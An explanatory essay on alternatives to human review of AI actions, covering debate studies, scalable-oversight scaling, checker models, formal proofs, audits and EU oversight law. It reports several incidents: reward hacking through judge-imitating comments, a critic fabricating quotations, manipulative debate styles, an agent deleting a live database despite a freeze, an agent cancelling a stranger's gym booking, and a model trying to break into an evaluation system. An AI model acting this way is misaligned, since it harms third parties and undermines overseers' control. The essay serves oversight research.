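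The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates alone. With so few, the 95% confidence interval around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. A group that starts at 41% would also move towards 50% if its members guessed again, so some of the 16-point gain may not have come from the arguments. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so it could not have gained in this way.

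Most of weighted voting's apparent advantage over a single judge comes from who the voters were. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes by combining the single judges' answers with those of people in another debate group. Members of this combined pool were individually right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate. Over that baseline, weighting votes by confidence added about 4 percentage points, and a simple majority vote added about 1. Letting people discuss the debate with one another didn't improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

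After a debate, people's confidence helped indicate whether their judgements were right. Judgements they made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but made up only 27.6% of all judgements. An organisation could accept these confident judgements and send the rest for a closer check.

### Can a debater win on style?

A model that learns to win debates might learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses as well as find errors. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily a model could do this by asking 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and name the culprit. One model accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom the story's readers had often blamed.

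In most of the debates, the researchers had one side use a manipulative technique, such as anchoring the judge on an early piece of information, making its argument longer, committing logical fallacies or using technical jargon. They applied each technique sometimes to the side telling the truth and sometimes to the other, while keeping the opponent's words the same.

Manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, because each was based on far fewer people. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side that used manipulation and moved none away from it, so the experiment probably overstates the effect of a typical attempt. It does show that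 style can sway people even when an opponent can reply. It doesn't show that models would pick up these techniques in training, because the researchers told the models to use them.

Only 30% of judges correctly identified which side was manipulative. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Warning judges about manipulation might help, although the ones who noticed it may have been more careful readers to begin with.

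Judges were right 63% of the time when the model accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. However, they used only four stories, and the real culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the difference could come from the stories. The two figures average about 52%, barely better than a coin toss on these difficult cases.

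Those whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is only a correlation, but it fits the earlier fact-checking experiment, in which raters did better with quotes and search results than with opposing arguments.

### Do weaker models make good judges?

People are too slow to judge the huge number of debates that training requires, so developers would have to rely mostly on AI judges. Carro and colleagues had eight models judge their debates, and the results varied widely. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had probably already learned most of the facts, so a debate could add little and might lead them to abandon a right answer.

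*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. In its version of debate, a model proposes a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle. An equally strong critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. In the consultancy version, there is no critic and the proposer argues for its own solution.

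They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. The table gives the change from consultancy to debate on a scale of 100:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
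| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions always occurred together, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone.

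The gains came mainly from fewer false approvals. In the successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and rejected right ones about as often as before. Dropping the later rounds made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit and uses far fewer resources than a full debate.

Using several AI judges can also correct individual mistakes, but identical models tend to make the same ones. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, gave some copies false beliefs and let the panels discuss each debate. Seven copies were no more accurate than three. When the researchers required three copies to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. A copy switched answers 25.8% of the time when it alone was right, but only 17.7% of the time when it alone was wrong.

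Mixed panels did better. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that drew on five different models. The researchers also gave the panel members different personal backgrounds to imitate, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models alone.

### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can prevent the problem described in the previous section, where a model in training learns to exploit the errors of an AI judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The reward came from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training.

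In the debate version, the model alternated between a solver role, in which it wrote a solution, and a critic role, in which it argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each exchange, and each role earned its share of the votes. If six votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic therefore gained whenever it exposed an error that the judge would otherwise have missed.

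| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key, a gain of two points. More importantly, it kept the solver's accuracy near its peak as training continued. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The solver had learned to insert comments that imitated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that holds it steady is more useful to them than the two-point gain suggests.

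When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic's critiques grew longer and it won almost every exchange, because the judge favoured length. They solved this by penalising critiques above a limit of 50 to 150 words, but critiques that short may leave no room to explain a subtle error. In a test with a deliberately weakened judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made that judge more reliable.

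They also tried rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn how to persuade the judge. This points to a limit that better debaters can't remove, because an error goes uncorrected if the judge doesn't believe the critic who found it.

These results are the best evidence so far that debate can improve training, but they come from maths problems with definite answers. Kenton and colleagues note that in a related study by Wells and co-authors, the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, even as the solver became more accurate. They suggest that the easier problems in that study may explain the difference. Both studies used AI judges, and neither shows how long a human judge would resist a critic trained to persuade people.

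### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

All these experiments use judges that are somewhat weaker than the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the gap widens. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or expose an opponent, and rated the players with the Elo system from chess:

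P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Equal players each win half the time, and an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then measured how a model's rating in each game changes with its general capability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena. Greater general capability helps more in some games than in others, so the same general gap produces different results:

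| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success with a general gap of 400 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Smaller gaps in capability make each step more reliable, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

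A judge who picks a debater at random is right half the time, so debate's success rate of 51.7% is only 3.4% of the way from guessing to always being right. Random play almost never wins the other three games, which makes debate seem further ahead of them than it is. Success generally falls further as the gap grows, and in debate it settles at about 50%.

One encouraging result is that more capable models were better judges of debates but not much better at winning them, at least in the main test. In Backdoor Code, however, greater capability helped the attacker more than the overseer.

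The exact percentages deserve little weight. The games are simple, the models were deceptive only because they were instructed to be, and Engels and colleagues extended straight lines fitted to models from early 2025 to get the results for large gaps. Chatbot Arena also measures people's preferences between answers, an imperfect guide to capability. The estimates are more useful as a warning that a method that works with a small gap may fail with a large one.

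### What the judge still has to get right

Debate narrows the question a person has to judge, which helps if people can answer the smaller question well. An officer who could never check a million steps may be able to check a date on a payslip in seconds. But if the dispute comes down to whether a family's gifts count as regular income, the officer may be no better placed to decide than before. Debate therefore doesn't show that human oversight is enough to make a system safe.

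A judge's average accuracy can also be misleading, because the debaters influence which question the judge answers. Suppose that 95% of the questions in benefits cases are like the payslip date and officers get 99% of them right, while the other 5% are matters of interpretation and officers get 60% of those right. Their average accuracy is 97%. But if a dishonest debater can always steer the dispute to a matter of interpretation, officers will be right in only 60% of the cases where it does. An office that wants to rely on debate should therefore test its judges on the questions that determined debaters choose, not on a random sample.

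Narrowing the task further can leave the judge with almost nothing to decide. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two strong models (the experts) that disagreed on an expert-level question to work together to find the exact point of disagreement, and let either one change its answer. Weak AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, compared with 49.2% after a debate and 57.0% after reading two independent arguments. But the experts nearly always reached agreement, and one judge that was checked accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always taking the first answer of the better expert in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time. The method's accuracy came from the experts, and Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest, although oversight is supposed to establish whether they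 are.

Even a judge who always reaches the right verdict may pick up a misleading impression from the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater can usually win with many different sets of true statements and is free to choose among them. In a debate about one self-employed claimant, it could keep selecting accurate details that make self-employed people in general look unreliable. The officer would decide that case correctly but carry the impression into the next one. In the paper's mathematical model, a bias in the debater's choices that is too small to change the verdict can convey more and more information over successive rounds. The paper proposes checking for persistent bias across several rounds, which limits this kind of influence but gives the judge more work.

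## What can replace human review of individual actions?

Debate can narrow a question, but someone still has to answer it for every case. An organisation can instead limit what the system can do, have another model check its actions, prove that its output meets a stated requirement, or audit the results afterwards. None of these methods requires a person to approve each action, though people still have to choose the limits, the requirements and what counts as a bad result.

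### Limits set in advance

A limit set in advance makes a harmful action impossible, or caps the harm it can do, whatever the agent decides. Common limits include:

- Restricted access, which gives the agent only the accounts, files and commands that its task requires.
- An isolated environment, in which the agent works on a copy of the data or on a machine without a connection to the outside world.
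- Reversibility rules, which let the agent act alone only where someone can undo the result, for example by restoring a backup.
- Spending caps, which stop the agent once it has used a fixed amount of money or computing time.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on automated software security, uses the term "action envelope" for a set of limits within which software may act by itself. An accountable person sets these limits beforehand, and any action outside them either needs approval or is unavailable to the software. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion, because an error then causes a setback rather than lasting harm. For example, a security program might block a suspicious internet address without approval, provided the block expires automatically.

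A spending cap makes the largest possible loss easy to calculate. If an agent can spend at most £20 a day and its owner checks the account once a week, a faulty agent can lose at most £140 between checks. In the headline of a blog post, Willison (2026) called for "default hard budget caps" on nearly everything. A hard cap stops the agent at the limit, while a soft cap only sends a warning, which the owner may not read.

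Limits are reliable only if something other than the model enforces them. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that the model only propose actions and that separate software authorise them. A rule that exists only in the model's prompt is open to prompt injection, because language models don't reliably distinguish instructions from data. Agents also break such rules without being attacked. Ghanem describes a 2025 trial of a coding platform in which the agent deleted a live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. The platform recovered the data from a snapshot. The vendor then separated test data from live data, made it easier to restore old versions and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

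Written guidance can still be useful. Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, found that explaining to an agent why an action would cause an outage steered it towards safer options better than simply prohibiting the action (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). Amazon also gives its agents narrow permissions and their own identities, so that its logs show which agent acted and for whom. The company sells agent services, so it would benefit if its customers stopped approving every action.

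### The agent that cancelled a stranger's booking

In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on an AI agent that had harmed a stranger while trying to book a gym class. A man named Andrew had asked it to get him into a popular class. The agent ran on the open-source program OpenClaw and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. It found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. It also cancelled the place of the person at the top of a waiting list, which moved Andrew from fourth to third.

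The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains the flaw in the booking system. It checked whether users had the right to make a booking or join a waiting list, but not whether a booking they cancelled was their own. When Andrew told the agent to undo the cancellation, the system correctly refused to let it add someone else to the list, so the stranger would have had to rejoin at the back.

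Accounts differ on whether Andrew had already asked to move up the list. According to The Next Web, the agent had cancelled the booking before he asked, while testing what it could do. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts the cancellation after his request. The order affects how much of the blame is his, but not which limits would have worked:

| Limit | Would it have stopped the cancellation? |
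| --- | --- |
| The gym's server checks who owns a booking before cancelling it | Yes |
| Software on Andrew's side lets the agent cancel only his bookings | Yes |
| The agent works in an isolated environment | No, because it needed the live booking site to do its job |
| The agent may take only reversible actions by itself | Only if someone had already classed cancellations as irreversible |
| A spending cap | No, because cancelling cost nothing |

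The server check is the best of these, since it protects customers from every agent and every dishonest person, but Andrew had no way to add it. He could have restricted the agent to his own bookings. Restricting it to the gym's website would not have been enough, because the harm happened there. A reversibility rule could easily have failed too, because people can often rebook a cancelled class, and the agent discovered only after removing the stranger's place that it couldn't restore it. A safer default would treat every deletion as irreversible until a test shows otherwise.

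Whether an approval prompt would have helped depends on its wording. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece from Unless, a company that sells AI agents, argues that a prompt would not have helped because the cancellation would have looked like part of the booking that Andrew wanted. That is plausible if the prompt had shown only a command and a string of letters and digits identifying the other customer. But Andrew tried to reverse the cancellation when he learned of it, so he would probably have rejected a clear request to remove another customer from the list. To word the request that clearly, the software would have to know that the booking belonged to someone else, and in that case it could block the cancellation itself.

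The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, still recommends human approval, particularly where an agent's actions may affect other people. In its response to the case, ASD (2026) also advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks and not to give them broad access. The advice on access is more useful here, because booking a gym class looks low-risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise recommends giving agents the least access they need for the shortest possible time. It also advises against deploying an agent that the organisation can't contain.

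Limiting what an agent can do doesn't ensure that its permitted actions are correct. Benefits software that can only write "award" or "refuse" can still refuse eligible families. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can read private files and send emails can leak the files. Isolation can fail in ways its designers didn't expect. AISI found that a model, given a test that a misconfiguration had made impossible to solve, had run code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

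People have to decide where to draw the boundary and when to move it. When an agent keeps running into a limit, its users have a reason to relax the limit, and each exception may seem reasonable at the time. Ghanem therefore wants organisations to treat every widening of the boundary as a formal decision and record who made it.

### When the checker has the same blind spots

Within the limits, a second model can check each proposed action for harm, as Claude Code's auto mode does. This checker can catch mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But a checker adds little if it tends to miss the errors that the first model makes.

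Ghanem shows this with a formula from research on software reliability. For a given case, let b be the chance that the system makes an error and t the chance that the checker would miss an error there. If they have nothing in common beyond finding the same cases hard, the share of all cases in which an error gets through is:

average of (b × t) = (average b) × (average t) + covariance of b and t

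The covariance measures how much b and t rise and fall together. It is zero if the system's difficulties are unrelated to the checker's, and positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both.

Suppose that the benefits software gets 10% of 10,000 applications wrong, and that its checker misses 10% of errors planted in applications at random. If all applications are equally hard, 100 of the 1,000 errors get through. Now suppose that 1,000 of the applicants are self-employed and that both models handle such cases badly. The software gets 55% of them wrong, and the checker misses 55% of the errors in them. For the other 9,000 applicants, both figures are 5%. The two averages are still 10%, but more than three times as many errors get through:

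| | Errors made | Errors that pass one checker | Errors that pass two such checkers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shared blind spot | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Shared blind spot | 1,000 | 325 | 168 |

About 303 of the 325 errors affect self-employed people. Adding a second checker of the same kind leaves 168 errors instead of 10. In the extreme case, where the checker misses every error the software makes, all 1,000 get through, even if the checker is excellent at finding other errors.

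An office can measure this overlap by dividing the checker's miss rate on the software's own errors by its miss rate on randomly planted ones. In the example, the rates are 32.5% and 10%, so the ratio is 3.25. A ratio of 1 would mean the misses are independent. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio separately for each type of error and again whenever either model changes.

The studies that Ghanem cites suggest that different models often make the same mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues tested programs that 12 models had written for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and a majority vote of five gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. Ron and colleagues found that voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from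 about 387 to 131, but the shared failures were concentrated where the program's specification was hard or ambiguous. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

Buying a checking model from a different company may help less than it seems, because companies train their models on much of the same public text and code. A conventional program that looks for one specific fault, such as a sum that doesn't add up, is unlikely to share a language model's blind spots, but it finds only the faults its programmers had in mind. People can also be a useful independent check, though less so if they read the machine's verdict before forming their own.

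In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the institute had expected.

People still have to decide what the checker should block, and find out how much it misses. AISI tested one of its monitors on examples of cheating that staff had identified by hand. Because the monitor may miss some cheating, AISI treats the monitor's counts as minimums.

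### What a proof checker verifies

A formal proof can rule out a type of error completely. The proof's author writes both the claim and the proof in a precise language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. In Lean, a widely used proof system, the checker is a core program called the kernel. The checker rejects invalid arguments, including persuasive ones that might win over a human rater or an AI judge.

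OpenAI used Lean for a result on the Fourier transform that it released on 24 November 2026. The transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its component frequencies. The usual method, the fast Fourier transform, needs about N log N operations for N samples. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that the result concerns linear circuits, a theoretical model in which each operation, or gate, forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. OpenAI proved that the minimum in this model is about N√(log N) gates.

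Within a day, a blogger known as Ikesan had rebuilt the formal proof on an Apple computer, which took about four hours. Ikesan found no unfinished steps and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Ikesan also tested a false version of the theorem, with a cube root in place of the square root, and the check rejected it.

To trust the theorem, someone has to read the statement that Lean checked, but nobody has to follow the 41-page paper. The reader must confirm that "gate", "cost" and "Fourier transform" mean the same in the code as they do to mathematicians. Maier compared the statements with the paper and found that they match. Lean's check doesn't cover a result in the paper on multiplying polynomials, because the code leaves it out. Reading statements is much less work than reading proofs. For an earlier set of OpenAI results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points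 out that a person checking the translation into Lean has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

People must also judge whether the theorem is the one they care about. An engineer who wants faster medical scanners would need to notice that this one counts only gates. It allows the weights to be any numbers, however awkward to compute with, and leaves out the time spent moving data in and out of memory, which is most of the running time of real programs. The possible reduction in operations is also modest. For a million samples, it is four- to fivefold at best, from about 20 million (N log N) to about 4.5 million (N√(log N)). Maier expects scanners and audio software to keep using the old method.

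Some safety requirements are precise enough to prove. The gym could prove that its server's code never lets one account cancel another account's booking. The benefits office could prove that its software never refuses an applicant whose recorded income and rent satisfy the rule. Such a proof would cover every possible application, including combinations of income and rent that no tester would think to try.

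It would not establish that the recorded income is correct, or that the rule is fair. Most real-world goals are difficult to state because they depend on words such as "reasonable" or "harmful", which can't be defined in a way that settles every case in advance. People often discover what they meant by such a word only when they have to decide an unexpected case. Proving that a system meets a real-world goal also requires a mathematical model of the world. To prove that a refusal letter won't mislead anyone, the office would need a model of how every claimant might read it.

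Even proofs about software depend on assumptions about the equipment that runs it. Ghanem gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved that its code meets its specification. That proof assumes that the hardware works as described and that the compiler correctly translates the code for the machine. A proof also cannot show whether the specification itself permits something harmful, which the people the system is for have to decide.

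### How many cases does an audit need?

Auditors can recognise a fault that nobody described beforehand, because they examine what the system did. But the harm may already have happened by then, and auditors need large samples to find rare faults.

Suppose that a share p of all decisions are faulty and an auditor checks n of them at random. Each decision has a chance of 1 − p of being sound, so the chance that the whole sample is clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the fault rate is below p, the office needs a sample so large that, if the rate were p, a clean result would be at most 5% likely:

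(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of the fraction is about −3, and when p is small, the bottom is very close to −p. The sample therefore has to contain about 3/p cases, all of them clean:

| Fault rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time at ten minutes per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |
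| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 500,000 hours |

This is why 500 harmless prescriptions in Utah's acne pilot could not rule out a harmful error rate of one in 200. Doing so would take about 600. If the auditor finds one fault, the sample has to grow to about 4.7/p, or 4,700 cases for a rate of one in 1,000. The formula also assumes that the auditor notices every fault in the sample, so an auditor who notices only half of them needs twice as many cases.

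Auditors can save work by sampling the groups they are most worried about. Suppose that self-employed people make up 2% of applicants, and that the software gets one in 20 of their cases wrong but makes no other errors. The overall error rate is then one in 1,000. An auditor drawing from all applications would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding an error, but 60 from self-employed people would be enough.

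People can still be harmed when an audit finds no faults. If the office makes 100,000 decisions a year and its fault rate is just below one in 1,000, it could pass the audit and still decide nearly 100 cases wrongly. For a fault that could blow up a chemical plant, even a rate of one in a million may be too high, and the operator can't wait for accidents to measure it. Limits and proofs are better suited to such faults. A major software update also means the audit needs a new sample, because the old one came from the previous version.

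Outcome monitoring tracks results for all cases instead of examining a few closely. The benefits office could measure how many refused families lose their homes within six months, how refusal rates differ between groups, and how often claimants win appeals. A sudden change would alert the office to a problem, but might not show which decisions were wrong or whether the software caused the problem.

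Ordinary technical monitoring isn't enough. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, notes that a model can become less accurate when its incoming data changes, even if processor and memory use look normal. Many of the studies propose designs or prototypes for better monitoring, but few test them in realistic conditions.

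Auditors also need good records. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that every action be recorded with the evidence the system used, its uncertainty, and the rule that authorised the action. People then have to decide what counts as a fault, investigate its cause and change the system.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Audits and reviews of every case don't show how many faults the reviewers miss, but the office can measure this by planting known errors among the ordinary files without telling reviewers where they are. It has to remove the planted files before they lead to a letter or a payment. If it also includes files it knows to be correct, it can measure how often reviewers "correct" something that was already right.

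If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. The office can use this rate to estimate how many real errors the reviewers missed. If the reviewers found 12 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 20 in total, of which they missed about eight.

The formula for clean audits also applies to a reviewer who catches nothing. Someone with a catch rate of 10% would miss 30 planted errors in a row only about 4% of the time, so after 30 misses the office can be 95% confident that the reviewer catches fewer than one in ten, which makes the review a rubber stamp. Override records offer a rougher test because, as Ghanem points out, a person who never overrides a system known to make errors isn't reviewing it.

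Planted errors can test automated reviewers too. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems searched software for security flaws without human help. Ghanem reports that they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%. They also found 18 previously unknown real flaws, but we can't calculate a catch rate for real flaws because nobody knows how many the software contained.

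The results are misleading if the planted errors don't resemble real ones. Reviewers who catch every misread payslip may still miss a misapplied rule. The office could reuse real mistakes from past cases, but these may be easier to spot than the ones nobody has found. Ghanem advises keeping test cases secret and replacing them regularly, because anyone who learns them can prepare for them.

Planted errors could also help an organisation choose between approving every action and auditing a sample. Ghanem predicts that when there are many actions, auditing a sample of those within firm limits will catch more errors than having people approve each one. Nobody has tested this directly, but an organisation could do so by planting the same kinds of error under both arrangements, counting how many are caught, and recording how much harm each error could have done before someone found it.

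The alternatives to case-by-case review fail in different ways, so an organisation can use one to cover another's gaps. The benefits office might prove that its software applies the income rule correctly, block the software from stopping an existing payment, have a second model read its letters, and audit a sample of its decisions every month.

| Method | Speed | Coverage | Typical failure | What people still do |
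| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits set in advance | Immediate | Every action of the restricted kind | Harm within the limits, or limits that are too wide | Draw the limits and decide when to change them |
| Checks by another model | Usually seconds, before the action | Every action it reads, including unforeseen mistakes | Misses the errors that the system tends to make, or blocks sound actions | Decide what it should block and measure what it misses |
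| Formal proof | Slow to prepare, but no delay for each action | Every case that fits the statement | A correct proof of the wrong requirement, or false assumptions | Write the requirement and judge whether it is the right one |
| Audits and outcome monitoring | Days to months after the action | A sample in detail, or all cases in outline | Finds harm late and misses rare faults | Define a fault, judge the sampled cases and act on the results |

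## What does the law ask of human overseers, and who answers when they fail?

Some laws require human oversight of automated decisions, so organisations can't always replace human review with an alternative. Two European Union laws matter most here. The AI Act sets rules for the design and use of AI systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over decisions that organisations make using their personal data.

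### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's oversight rules cover only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples such as exam scoring, CV-sorting software, credit scoring and some systems that control access to public services. The benefits office's software would almost certainly count as high-risk.

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

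- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The office, as the deployer, has a separate duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

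Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output, so an officer on the loop could satisfy it. It also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a watch list. In those cases, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

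None of these duties applies yet. Amendments passed this year postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The rules were delayed partly because Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that providers can follow to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

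Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels has only gained time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. But the delay also leaves benefit claimants and job applicants without Article 14's protection for about another year.

### Why awareness is not enough

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be kept aware of automation bias, and it may be the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this duty misses many of the causes. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload, the training, the working environment and what happens to staff who make mistakes. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties.

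Suppose the vendor warns officers on every screen not to over-rely on the score, but the office gives them two minutes per file. The officers may know what automation bias is and still approve wrong refusals, because they have no time to look for errors. The experiments on over-reliance described earlier also suggest that general warnings offer little protection.

Laux and Ruschemeier therefore interpret the Act more strictly. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so they think a notice that changes nothing shouldn't be enough. They also argue that deployers should have to address the causes they control, since Article 26 requires them to give overseers the necessary support. This reading is plausible, but a vendor could reply that the text requires only awareness.

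The duty would be hard to enforce under either reading. A regulator can't observe awareness directly, and a single wrong approval doesn't prove bias, because the officer might have misunderstood the rule. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could examine working conditions and records, including timestamps that show how quickly staff made decisions.

Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The ratio is 75%, so the result fails the provider's test, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who accepts the result may be deferring to the machine, or may have sensibly decided that one candidate is too small a difference to show unfairness.

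A rule aimed only at over-reliance could also lead providers to design systems that encourage overseers to doubt every output. Overseers would then catch more errors, but they would also change more outputs that were correct.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements can change with the evidence. They mention testing each oversight arrangement as a possible gold standard, but expect lawmakers to find it too expensive. Testing still has an important advantage, because measuring officers' catch and false-correction rates lets a regulator see that oversight is failing without having to prove what any officer was thinking. The evidence on several remedies is mixed, so a reference to research alone would leave providers free to pick the studies that suit them.

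### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, people must have safeguards. For contracts and consent, these include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

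Under EU guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having an employee sign each decision. Organisations that break the rules on automated decisions can face large fines, such as the €825 million fine against Uber that Rijo (2026) cites in *Explaining automated decision-making*.

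The EU's Court of Justice went further in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay a debt. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

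Without this ruling, both companies could have avoided Article 22. The bank could have said that a person had made its decision, and SCHUFA could have said that it hadn't decided anything. The applicant would have had trouble getting an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a decision can count as automated even when the person at the end of the process has real power to decide differently. An organisation could therefore meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

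The judgment doesn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes heavy, and approval rates are an unreliable guide to how heavy it is. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers might have deferred to the system, or checked each case and usually agreed.

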